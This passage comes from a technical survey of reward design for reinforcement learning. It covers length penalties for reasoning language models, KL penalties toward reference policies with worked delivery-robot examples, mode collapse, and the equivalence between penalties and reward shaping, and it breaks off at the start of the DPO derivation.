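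$$r = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

R is the task reward, which can be any score from 0 to 1, and ℓ̄ is the group's mean length. With α = 0.5, an answer of average length with a task reward of 0.9 gets a final reward of 0.6. An answer half as long with a task reward of 0.5 gets only 0.4, and an answer with a task reward of 0 gets nothing at any length. A model trained this way reached 88.7% on MATH-500 with 2,405 tokens and 44.0% on AIME 2024 with 8,760, scoring higher than ordinary GRPO on both tests with far fewer tokens. This penalty also shifts with the group's average length, yet the model had not collapsed after 800 steps, so relative comparison doesn't always cause collapse.

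For each input, the RecGPT team set a length budget based on the shorter outputs that passed a quality threshold. They penalised only acceptable outputs that exceeded this budget, so there was no further pressure to shorten those already within it. With a fixed budget for all inputs, quality had recovered to 74.0% with a median of 42 tokens. Separate budgets raised quality to 75.2% and reduced the median to 24 tokens. After the team also made the weight adjustable and switched to a multiplicative reward, quality reached 78.6% with a median of 14 tokens, and 98.5% of outputs still contained explicit reasoning.

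### A charge that falls with difficulty

A designer can also reduce the charge on questions that the model seldom solves. One such method, the adaptive length penalty (ALP), uses

$$r = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(a,\,\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where a is the share of the model's answers to that question that are correct. With β = 0.0001, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens loses 0.36 if the model solves the question 90% of the time and 0.04 if it solves it 10% of the time. The learner can therefore write at length on questions it never solves and lose very little.

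Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, guard against this. Their length penalty starts only near the maximum length and rises from 0 to 1 over the remaining tokens. For correct answers, they multiply the penalty by the solve rate. Wrong answers and answers that run out of tokens are penalised without this reduction. Halfway through the penalised range, a correct answer loses 0.1 if the solve rate is 20% and 0.45 if it is 90%, while a wrong answer loses 0.5.

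They trained one 15-billion-parameter model with this difficulty-based length penalty and another with the same penalty at full strength for every answer. The model with the difficulty-based penalty scored 78.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 71.7% for the other, and used only 2% more tokens. On the problems where the full-strength model did worst, accuracy was 22% with the difficulty-based penalty and 10% without it. Part of that difference may be luck, because choosing problems on which one model did badly favours the other. But the difficulty-based penalty also gave higher accuracy on all three of their other tests, by 0.9 to 3.1 points.

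These methods assume that harder questions benefit from more reasoning. He et al. tested this by sampling 64 answers to each question from models they hadn't trained further. Length made the most difference on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer. On the hardest questions, longer answers were hardly more accurate.

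He and colleagues compare the accuracy of the longer and shorter halves of each group of answers. If the longer half is more accurate, they add ℓ/L to every reward in the group. If the shorter half is more accurate, they subtract it. With this rule, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% and 6,907 tokens over four tests, compared with 54.9% and 7,389 tokens with ALP. The rule can still reward a wrong answer for being long, so some incentive to pad remains.

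### What shorter reasoning costs

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the models and training methods differ. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared methods under matched conditions, without a KL penalty. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO, which gives shorter correct answers more weight in training, and varied the strength of each penalty. They also trained two versions without a length penalty. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and the DeepSeek model on programming, with ALP and without a length penalty.

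In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base did best with an ALP setting that gave answers of about 6,600 tokens, reaching 24.7%. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and reached 19.5%. But Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best results with ALP. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

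Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations for the peak in the DeepSeek model. The peak remained when every method had the same computing time, so too little training text doesn't explain the results of the models with short answers. It also remained when they doubled the limit on answer length during testing, so that limit didn't make the longest answers less accurate.

Researchers found that longer reasoning often made a model's most common answer more accurate while scattering its individual answers more widely. Suppose 30 of 64 attempts give the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but a single attempt succeeds only 47% of the time. A designer who takes the most common answer from many attempts may therefore want longer reasoning than one who uses a single attempt.

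Rewarding shorter reasoning lowers accuracy on some hard questions. For the Qwen models on AIME 2025, every large cut in length reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues' own method gradually raises the weight on brevity and lowers it when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no change in overall accuracy, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. A designer who wants answers this short may have to accept some loss of accuracy on hard questions.

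Padding and repetition result from how designers specified the preference, because the model gets more reward for text that nobody wants. Guessing is harder to classify. On hard questions, it is correct behaviour if the designer would give up 15 percentage points of accuracy to save 4,096 tokens. Otherwise, the length penalty is too high. The collapse in Lee and colleagues' first experiment appears to be a failure of training, because the final model scored worse even on the reward that included the penalty. Computing that reward for several saved versions of a model can help distinguish these cases. If the reward rises while the answers get worse, the formula or its weight is wrong. If reward and answer quality both fall, the training method is the more likely cause.

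## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A program can easily measure length in order to penalise it, but fluent English and considerate driving are much harder to put into a formula. A designer may already have a policy that behaves in these ways, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or a model trained to imitate human drivers. The designer can then use that policy as the reference and penalise the learner for departing from it.

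### The objective and its solution

In a task with one decision, the learner maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

The short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) starts from the answer and shows that no other policy does better. The answer is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

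where Z is the sum of π_ref(a)e^{r(a)/β} over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}+\beta\log Z$$

Putting this expression into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The learner can't influence the first term. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

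Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes the short route 20% of the time and the quiet route 80%. With β = 0.1, the two routes have weights of 0.2e¹⁰ ≈ 4,405 and 0.8e⁸ ≈ 2,385, so the trained robot takes the short route about 65% of the time. This mixture has an average task reward of 0.930 and a penalty of 0.047, so it scores about 0.88. Always taking the short route would score 0.839, and copying the reference policy would score 0.840.

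If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. π_ref(a) cancels, leaving the softmax rule, in which each action's probability is proportional to e^{r(a)/β}. The table gives the share of deliveries made by the short route under both references.

| Penalty weight β | Reference with 20% short, 80% quiet | Uniform reference (entropy bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 98% |
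| 0.1 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 60% |
| 2 | 22% | 52% |

An entropy bonus can make the robot use the quiet route more often, but never more often than the short one.

In longer tasks the learner incurs a penalty at every step. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, give the solution, which has the same form with Q-values in place of rewards:

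$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{ref}(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{ref}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

These Q-values include the penalties on later steps, so an action gets a lower value if it leads to states where the learner could do well only by departing far from the reference.

### Why the response is gradual

A fixed bonus makes the robot's best policy jump from one route to the other, but with a KL penalty the mixture shifts smoothly as β changes. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain the difference:

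$$-D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{ref}(a)$$

The penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a fixed amount, β log π_ref(a), for each action. Without the entropy bonus, the fixed amounts would act like any other bonus. At β = 0.1 they are −0.161 for the short route and −0.022 for the quiet one, which gives totals of 0.839 and 0.778, so the robot would always take the short route. Above β = 0.2/log 4 ≈ 0.144 it would always take the quiet one. The entropy bonus turns the straight line relating the objective to the probability of the short route into a curve that peaks between 0 and 100%. At β ≈ 0.144 the peak is at 50%.

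A small error in β therefore causes only a small error in behaviour. The drawback is that the robot never always uses the same route. A designer who wants every delivery to go by the quiet route can't get this from a reference policy that sometimes takes the short one, however large β is.

### A prior updated by evidence

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and normalises the result to give a posterior probability. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) propose treating the reference policy as the prior, e^{r(a)/β} as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior.

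Before training, the odds of the robot taking the short route are 1 to 4. The short route's reward is higher by 0.2. At β = 0.1, this difference counts as evidence that multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 4, a probability of about 65%. At β = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.5 and the probability is 27%. A larger penalty weight β therefore makes the same difference in reward count as weaker evidence.

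Korbak and colleagues treat e^{r(a)/β} in their derivation as the probability that an action is "optimal", which requires rewards of zero or less. This is no real restriction, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the solution unchanged. But nobody has observed this optimality in the ordinary sense, and the designer still has to decide how much it should count as evidence. They acknowledge that their reading gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

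Korbak and colleagues find the reading useful because it makes the designer think about a whole distribution of behaviour. If a language model is trained only to maximise reward, its optimal policy is to produce only the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Few people would want a chatbot to give the same reply every time, although Korbak and colleagues concede that a translation system's users might care only about the best output. They define the desired distribution first and then find a way to approximate it. For example, to stop a model from swearing, a designer could set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all the others. If the trained model then behaves badly, either the designer chose the wrong target or training failed to reach it.

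Statisticians have long read a squared penalty on a model's weights in a similar way. In the simplest case, they measure a single weight w, obtain the value y, and choose w to minimise

$$(y-w)^2+\lambda w^2$$

The minimum is at w = y/(1 + λ). A measurement of 3 thus gives an estimate of 1.5 when λ = 1 and 0.6 when λ = 4. The same estimate follows from Bayes' rule if the measurement error is Gaussian with variance σ² and the prior for w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

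$$\frac{(y-w)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the penalised objective with λ = σ²/τ², so a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior around zero. The KL penalty is closely parallel but differs in two ways. Minimising the objective with the squared penalty gives only the most probable value of the weight, whereas the solution with a KL penalty is a full posterior distribution. The Gaussian is a prior over a model's parameters, while the reference policy is a prior over actions.

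### What a reference policy can express

Dividing the solution for one action by the solution for another cancels Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base much of their analysis on the result:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

A reference policy expresses a preference as odds, and multiplying the log of those odds by β gives the preference's value in reward. The robot's reference policy favours the quiet route by 4 to 1, so this preference is worth β log 4, which is 0.14 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.5. If both routes earned the same reward, the robot would keep the 4-to-1 odds at every β.

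A low reference probability is weak protection against an unwanted action. If the reference takes an action one time in a million, the solution still favours that action over one the reference almost always takes if its reward is higher by more than 13.8β. That threshold is 1.38 at β = 0.1 but only 0.014 at β = 0.001. The solution rules an action out completely only if its reference probability is exactly zero, and then it does so however high the action's reward.

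Very low probabilities can also disrupt training. For continuous actions such as steering, the reference is often a Gaussian distribution. If the learner's distribution has the same standard deviation σ and its mean differs by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when σ = 0.1 and 50 when σ = 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference whose average action reached 60% of optimal performance. As the researchers narrowed its spread, the penalty and the learner's updates grew explosively, and learning slowed or failed. A reference model fitted to a few demonstrations may therefore harm training if its spread is too narrow, even if its average action is good.

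Mixing the reference with a uniform policy limits this problem. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) train a reward-seeking policy and a punishment-avoiding policy together, each serving as the other's reference. Early in training, either policy may strongly favour the wrong actions and so suppress alternatives that the other should explore. Wang and Uchibe therefore replace a fraction ε of each reference with a uniform policy. With four actions and ε = 0.1, every action then has a reference probability of at least 2.5%.

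The penalty also preserves features of the reference that the designer may not care about. *Anchored Policy Optimization* makes this objection for language models, where the penalty pulls the learner towards the reference's exact probabilities, although the designer may only want it to stay among outputs that are plausible under the reference. Likewise, if the reference is a model of human drivers that reproduces both courtesy and tailgating, a KL penalty favours both, and the designer has to discourage tailgating through the reward.

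### Reference policies learned during training

The learner can also build its own reference policy. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) train a "default policy" alongside the main policy to imitate it. They hide part of the state from the default policy, so it can learn only what the main policy does on average across situations that the default policy can't tell apart.

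If a four-legged robot walks to targets on its left and right equally often, a default policy that senses the robot's joints but not the target learns how to walk and gives left and right turns equal probability. The robot then incurs almost no penalty for walking, but a penalty of β log 2 ≈ 0.69β for committing to a left turn. Galashov and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated robot. The divergence was low while the robot walked between targets and rose sharply near each target, where it had to stop and turn.

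The method depends on hiding information from the default policy. Tirumala and colleagues point out that a default policy with full information and enough capacity would copy the main policy, so the penalty would fall to zero.

Galashov and colleagues tested three simulated bodies (a jumping ball, a four-legged robot and a humanoid). They ran each experiment five times and used an entropy bonus as the baseline. The default policy clearly sped up learning for the two complex bodies in tasks with sparse rewards, which are given only on reaching a goal, such as collecting an apple in a maze. In most of these tasks, a default policy that sensed only the body worked best. With dense rewards, which give feedback at every step, or with the jumping ball, the default policy had little or no effect. Galashov and colleagues suggest that dense rewards already guide learning strongly and that a simple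 body has few behaviours worth sharing. With dense rewards, even a default policy trained in advance on the same task brought no improvement.

A second set of experiments used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with 648 possible actions. An entropy bonus did poorly because most of the actions are of little use and a uniform reference gives them all the same probability. The simplest learned default policy ignored the state and tracked how often the learner used each action. It came to choose forward movement about 70% of the time and backward movement about 10%, and it improved results considerably. The gain disappeared when the learner had a smaller set of actions chosen by people, so the default policy apparently served the same purpose as the human selection.

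Galashov and colleagues meant their default policy as a hint to speed up learning. Unlike a potential-based bonus, however, it can change which policy is best, because the learner gives up some reward to act similarly in situations that give the default policy the same input.

### Human behaviour as the reference

A reference policy based on human play more clearly expresses a designer's preference. In self-play, a learner trains against copies of itself. This works well for chess, but where players also have to cooperate, the copies may settle on conventions that people don't share. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and hardly anyone wins without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

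Researchers first applied the penalty while the program was choosing its moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search method that penalises departures from a model trained to imitate human players. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the method predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher against copies of that model. With a weight of 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

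*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty to training. Its program, Diplodocus, draws each player's penalty weight at random from a set of values, to allow for differences in how closely players follow human habits. For most of its own moves it uses a weight of 0.0001. If the imitation model prefers one move to another by 100 to 1, that preference is worth 0.46 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.00046 at 0.0001, in a game where the total score is 1. Diplodocus therefore models other players as playing much like people, while it plays mostly to win.

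Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different sets of weights, played in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six humans. The table also gives scores from separate games among programs. An equal share for seven players is about 14%.

| Program | Training | Score among programs | Score among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with weights of 0.01 and 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
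| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation model | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors are 1 point among programs and 3 to 4 points among humans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus beat the best human players, or that the tournament alone shows a difference in strength between it and BRBot. Its advantage over DORA is much clearer. DORA became worse at predicting human moves as it trained, as did a program that started from the imitation model but trained without a penalty. With the penalty, Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

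Driving also needs shared conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They fitted a reference policy to varying amounts of recorded human driving. To test a trained policy, they let it control one car while all other road users repeated recorded movements.

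| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of data, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions by about two thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of tests. Cars without the penalty sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps where the penalised cars waited. However, the penalised cars left the road about twice as often, and with only ten minutes of data they had more collisions overall. The recorded road users couldn't react to the car, so the test only approximates driving among people.

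Other driving projects use different references. In *SPACeR* (2025), the reference model has access to the full traffic situation, while each car acts on its own partial view. This reverses the arrangement of Galashov and colleagues, who gave the reference less information than the learner. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) used a reference from one city to train cars for another. The aim was for the cars to keep human habits and adapt where the new streets required it.

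Cornelisse and colleagues, like the new-cities project, penalise the forward KL divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the usual reverse KL, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). The forward KL penalty becomes infinite if the learner never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes, but it does not rule out actions that the reference never takes. Galashov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two penalties in one of their robot tasks.

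### Why variety can disappear

Designers often use a KL penalty to keep a language model's answers varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimal solution to the penalised objective often has little variety, in which case even perfect training would not keep the answers varied.

When rewards are unequal, a low penalty weight β can almost eliminate the worse answer. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes e^{0.1/β} times as likely as the other. That factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but above 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, which is reportedly a common value. An entropy bonus has the same effect.

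The other cause applies when all correct answers earn the same reward, as in mathematics. The relative odds of two correct answers then stay the same as in the reference. If the model originally wrote one correct solution 1,000 times as often as another, it should still do so after training, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. *SAGE* (2026) likewise states that the penalty limits exploration to what the reference already makes likely.

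Keeping the old odds doesn't reduce variety, but fails to increase it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the exact solution also makes a correct answer more likely on every question that the reference sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts should rise too. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequent problem in which training improves success on a single attempt but reduces it over many attempts. The exact solution can't explain that decline, so the training process or the limits of the model must contribute.

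GX-Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a small language model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. This is more one-sided than the formula predicts, unless the original model almost never wrote 2. Random drift towards one answer may be the cause, since the objective barely opposes it when the rewards are equal and β is low.

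Researchers disagree about how much reverse KL contributes to mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats it as the cause and forward KL as the ideal remedy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse occurs when the model can't represent the target distribution π* exactly. Maximising the usual objective minimises D_KL(π ‖ π*), and such a model can reduce this divergence by concentrating on a few reliable outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising expected return, which the penalty opposes.

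Changing the penalty to forward KL also changes the target. At the optimum, a slight increase in the probability of any action must bring the same gain, Λ, so r(a) + βπ_ref(a)/π(a) = Λ. Solving for the policy gives the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(a)}{\Lambda-r(a)}$$

Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With forward KL, the delivery robot takes the short route for 65% of deliveries at β = 0.1 and 28% at β = 0.5, almost the same as with reverse KL. The results differ at low weights. At β = 0.02, the robot still takes the quiet route about 8% of the time with forward KL, compared with 0.02% with reverse KL.

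Forward KL slows the loss of variety without preventing it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most β(1 − π_ref(best))/Δ, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next. For the robot at β = 0.001, this limit is 0.4%. More variety isn't always better. In the experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL gave better results in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers too random.

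GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method sets a threshold for good answers and picks the good answer z that is most likely under the reference. Every good answer y then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(z)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

Substituting this reward into the solution for reverse KL cancels π_ref(y) and makes all good answers equally likely. If both of the robot's routes count as good and β = 0.1, the quiet route is z and keeps its reward of 0.8. The short route's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.8 + 0.1 log 4 ≈ 0.94, and the robot takes each route half the time. The method ignores differences in reward above the threshold, which suits a designer who regards all good answers as equally useful.

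In the number-writing task, many runs with this method produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On creative questions, a chat model gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Its answers were no more varied than GRPO's by a measure based on meaning. In one drug-discovery task, a model found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules instead of 6,569, but the molecules were not more varied in structure. The method makes individual good answers equally likely, so hundreds of near-identical molecules can still be more likely in total than a single unusual one.

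## When a penalty and a change of reward are equivalent

A KL penalty pulls a learner towards a reference policy, and a well-chosen reward can do the same. Where the two produce exactly the same behaviour, a designer can use whichever is easier to implement or check. To test such a claim on the delivery robot, suppose its rewards are 1.0 for the short route and 0.8 for the quiet one, its reference policy takes the quiet route 80% of the time, and the penalty weight is β = 0.5. The fully trained robot then takes the quiet route for about 73% of deliveries. Its score, meaning average reward minus penalty, is 0.847.

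### A reference policy written as a reward

A KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed amount, β log π_ref(a), for each action, so a designer could add these fixed amounts to the reward. At β = 0.5 the amount is −0.805 for the short route and −0.112 for the quiet one, which brings their rewards to 0.195 and 0.688. With an entropy bonus of the same weight, the robot again takes the quiet route 73% of the time. Without the entropy bonus, it takes the quiet route every time, because that route has the higher reward.

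Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version for tasks with many steps. A designer can replace the reference policy π₀ with another one, π₁, and keep the same optimal policy by changing the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}$$

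Both reference policies must give every action a positive probability, or the logarithm becomes infinite. If the robot's new reference is an even split, the correction subtracts 0.458 from the short route's reward and adds 0.235 to the quiet route's. The rewards become 0.542 and 1.035, but the quiet route's share stays at 73% and the score stays at 0.847.

The correction contains β, so it is right for only one penalty weight. If the designer keeps these corrected rewards and the even split but lowers β to 0.1, the robot takes the quiet route 99% of the time. With the original rewards and reference, the same change would have reduced the quiet route's share to 35%. As β falls, a preference loses influence if it is in the reference policy but gains influence if it is in the reward. A designer who expects to adjust β during development therefore has to decide which response is right.

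Adamczyk and colleagues also show how to reuse a trained policy when the reward changes. The learner can use its old policy as the new reference and train only on the change in reward. It then reaches the same optimum as it would by training on the whole new reward with the original reference. If the designer adds 0.1 to the quiet route's reward, both procedures raise that route's share from 73% to 77%.

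This matters when a designer trains in rounds and uses each trained policy as the reference for the next. If the reward stays the same, the second round in effect adds it again, so two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25. The quiet route's share falls to 64%, even though the designer keeps the penalty weight at 0.5.

### Hints under a penalty

For an ordinary learner, a shaping bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that this remains true with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The shaping bonuses still add up to the same total for every policy and don't affect the penalty, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. The optimal Q-values and the optimal value of the state fall by Φ(s), so the differences between them stay the same, and the optimal policy depends only on those differences and the reference.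 If the robot's starting state has a potential of 3, its routes are worth −2.0 and −2.2 and its score is −2.153, but it still takes the quiet route 73% of the time. The shaping bonus must meet the same conditions as without a penalty, and the designer must also keep β and the reference policy unchanged.

A penalised learner is much more sensitive than an ordinary one to bonuses that lack this form. If the designer adds 0.1 to the quiet route's reward, an ordinary learner still always takes the short route, but with the penalty the quiet route's share rises from 73% to 77%. Under the penalty, even a tiny bonus of the wrong form has some effect on the final policy.

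The converse, that any bonus which leaves the penalised optimum unchanged must be potential-based, has one exception. Skalse and colleagues include it in their version of the result, but Adamczyk and colleagues omit it. Suppose the quiet route passes a gate that is open half the time, and the designer adds 0.3 to the reward when it is open and subtracts 0.3 when it is closed. This bonus needn't come from any potential, but its average is zero, so the optimal policy stays the same. But if the gate starts to be open 80% of the time, the bonus averages 0.18 and acts as a preference for the quiet route.

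### Protection against a changed reward

A penalty also has an interpretation as a game. Imagine an opponent who sees the robot's policy and then changes the rewards to make it do badly. The opponent lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) means an increase, and has to respect a budget:

$$\sum_a\pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1$$

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the most this opponent can take from a policy is exactly its KL penalty. For a single decision, the proof takes two steps. Write q(a) for π_ref(a)e^{Δ(a)/β}, so that Δ(a) = β log(q(a)/π_ref(a)). The policy's average loss is then

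$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)=\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Because the q(a) add up to at most 1, the last sum can't be negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The opponent therefore does the most damage with

$$\Delta(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

This lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of the others. For the trained robot at β = 0.5, the short route's reward falls by 0.153 and the quiet route's rises by 0.047, so both become 0.847, which is also the robot's score. The table compares four policies.

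| Policy | Average reward | Average reward after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| Always the quiet route | 0.800 | 0.688 |
| Copy of the reference (80% quiet) | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Trained with the penalty (73% quiet) | 0.854 | 0.847 |

(For the two policies that always take the same route, the opponent can get as close to the figure in the last column as it likes without quite reaching it.)

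In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a general result of this kind for any convex penalty, in tasks with many steps. The opponent may choose any reward, but moving away from the original one counts against it by an amount that the shape of the penalty determines. They also prove that the penalised optimum is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward. They find this striking because it means that a learner with a penalty still maximises some reward in the usual sense.

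In the robot example, however, both routes are worth 0.847 under the worst-case reward, so every policy is optimal, including always taking the short route. A designer couldn't train an ordinary learner on that reward and expect it to choose the quiet route 73% of the time. The penalty selects one mixture of routes because the opponent's choice depends on the policy, whereas a fixed reward stays the same whatever the policy.

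Brekelmans and colleagues found the same balancing in a grid world where the learner earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water, until every action there had the same value. With a smaller penalty weight, the policy was close to deterministic and protected only against smaller reductions in reward.

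The guarantee covers only reward changes within the opponent's budget, and under that budget the opponent can never lower one reward without raising another. For example, the short route's reward can fall to 0.85 while the quiet route's rises to 0.85, and the robot then earns 0.85. But if the quiet route's reward falls to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the robot earns about 0.78, well below the guaranteed 0.847. A designer who worries that a reward is too high in one place therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

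The guarantee also depends on how the designer writes the objective. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards an even split produce the same policy, which at β = 0.5 takes the short route 60% of the time. With the KL penalty, the worst change lowers the short route's reward by 0.09 and raises the quiet route's by 0.11. With the entropy bonus, the same calculation raises both rewards to about 1.26, so the bonus seems to protect only against increases. The two objectives differ by the constant β log 2, or about 0.35, which does not affect behaviour but shifts every figure in the guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues trace some odd earlier conclusions to this constant, including the claim that a stronger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust, and recommend using the KL divergence for this kind of analysis.

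### Reading a reward from a policy

The formula for the penalised optimum can also be solved for the reward of an action, which is β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) plus the constant β log Z. For the robot, the first term is 0.153 for the short route and −0.047 for the quiet one, which gives the correct gap of 0.2 between their rewards. Calculating the rewards themselves, 1.0 and 0.8, also requires the constant β log Z = 0.847, which can't be determined from the policies. β can't be determined from them either, and someone who assumed β = 0.1 would calculate a gap of 0.04 from the same two policies.

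In longer tasks there is more freedom. Adamczyk and colleagues use a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who showed that for any policy with positive probabilities, and any function v of the state, the reward

$$R(s,a,s')=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{ref}(a|s)}+v(s)-\gamma v(s')$$

makes that policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s). The designer can choose v freely, and changing it amounts to adding a potential-based bonus. The policy thus determines the reward only up to the bonuses that would have left it unchanged.

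*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses this inversion to train language models on human judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual approach fits a reward model to their choices and then trains the language model on that reward with a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip the reward model. In the derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function σ. Expressing both rewards through the policy gives

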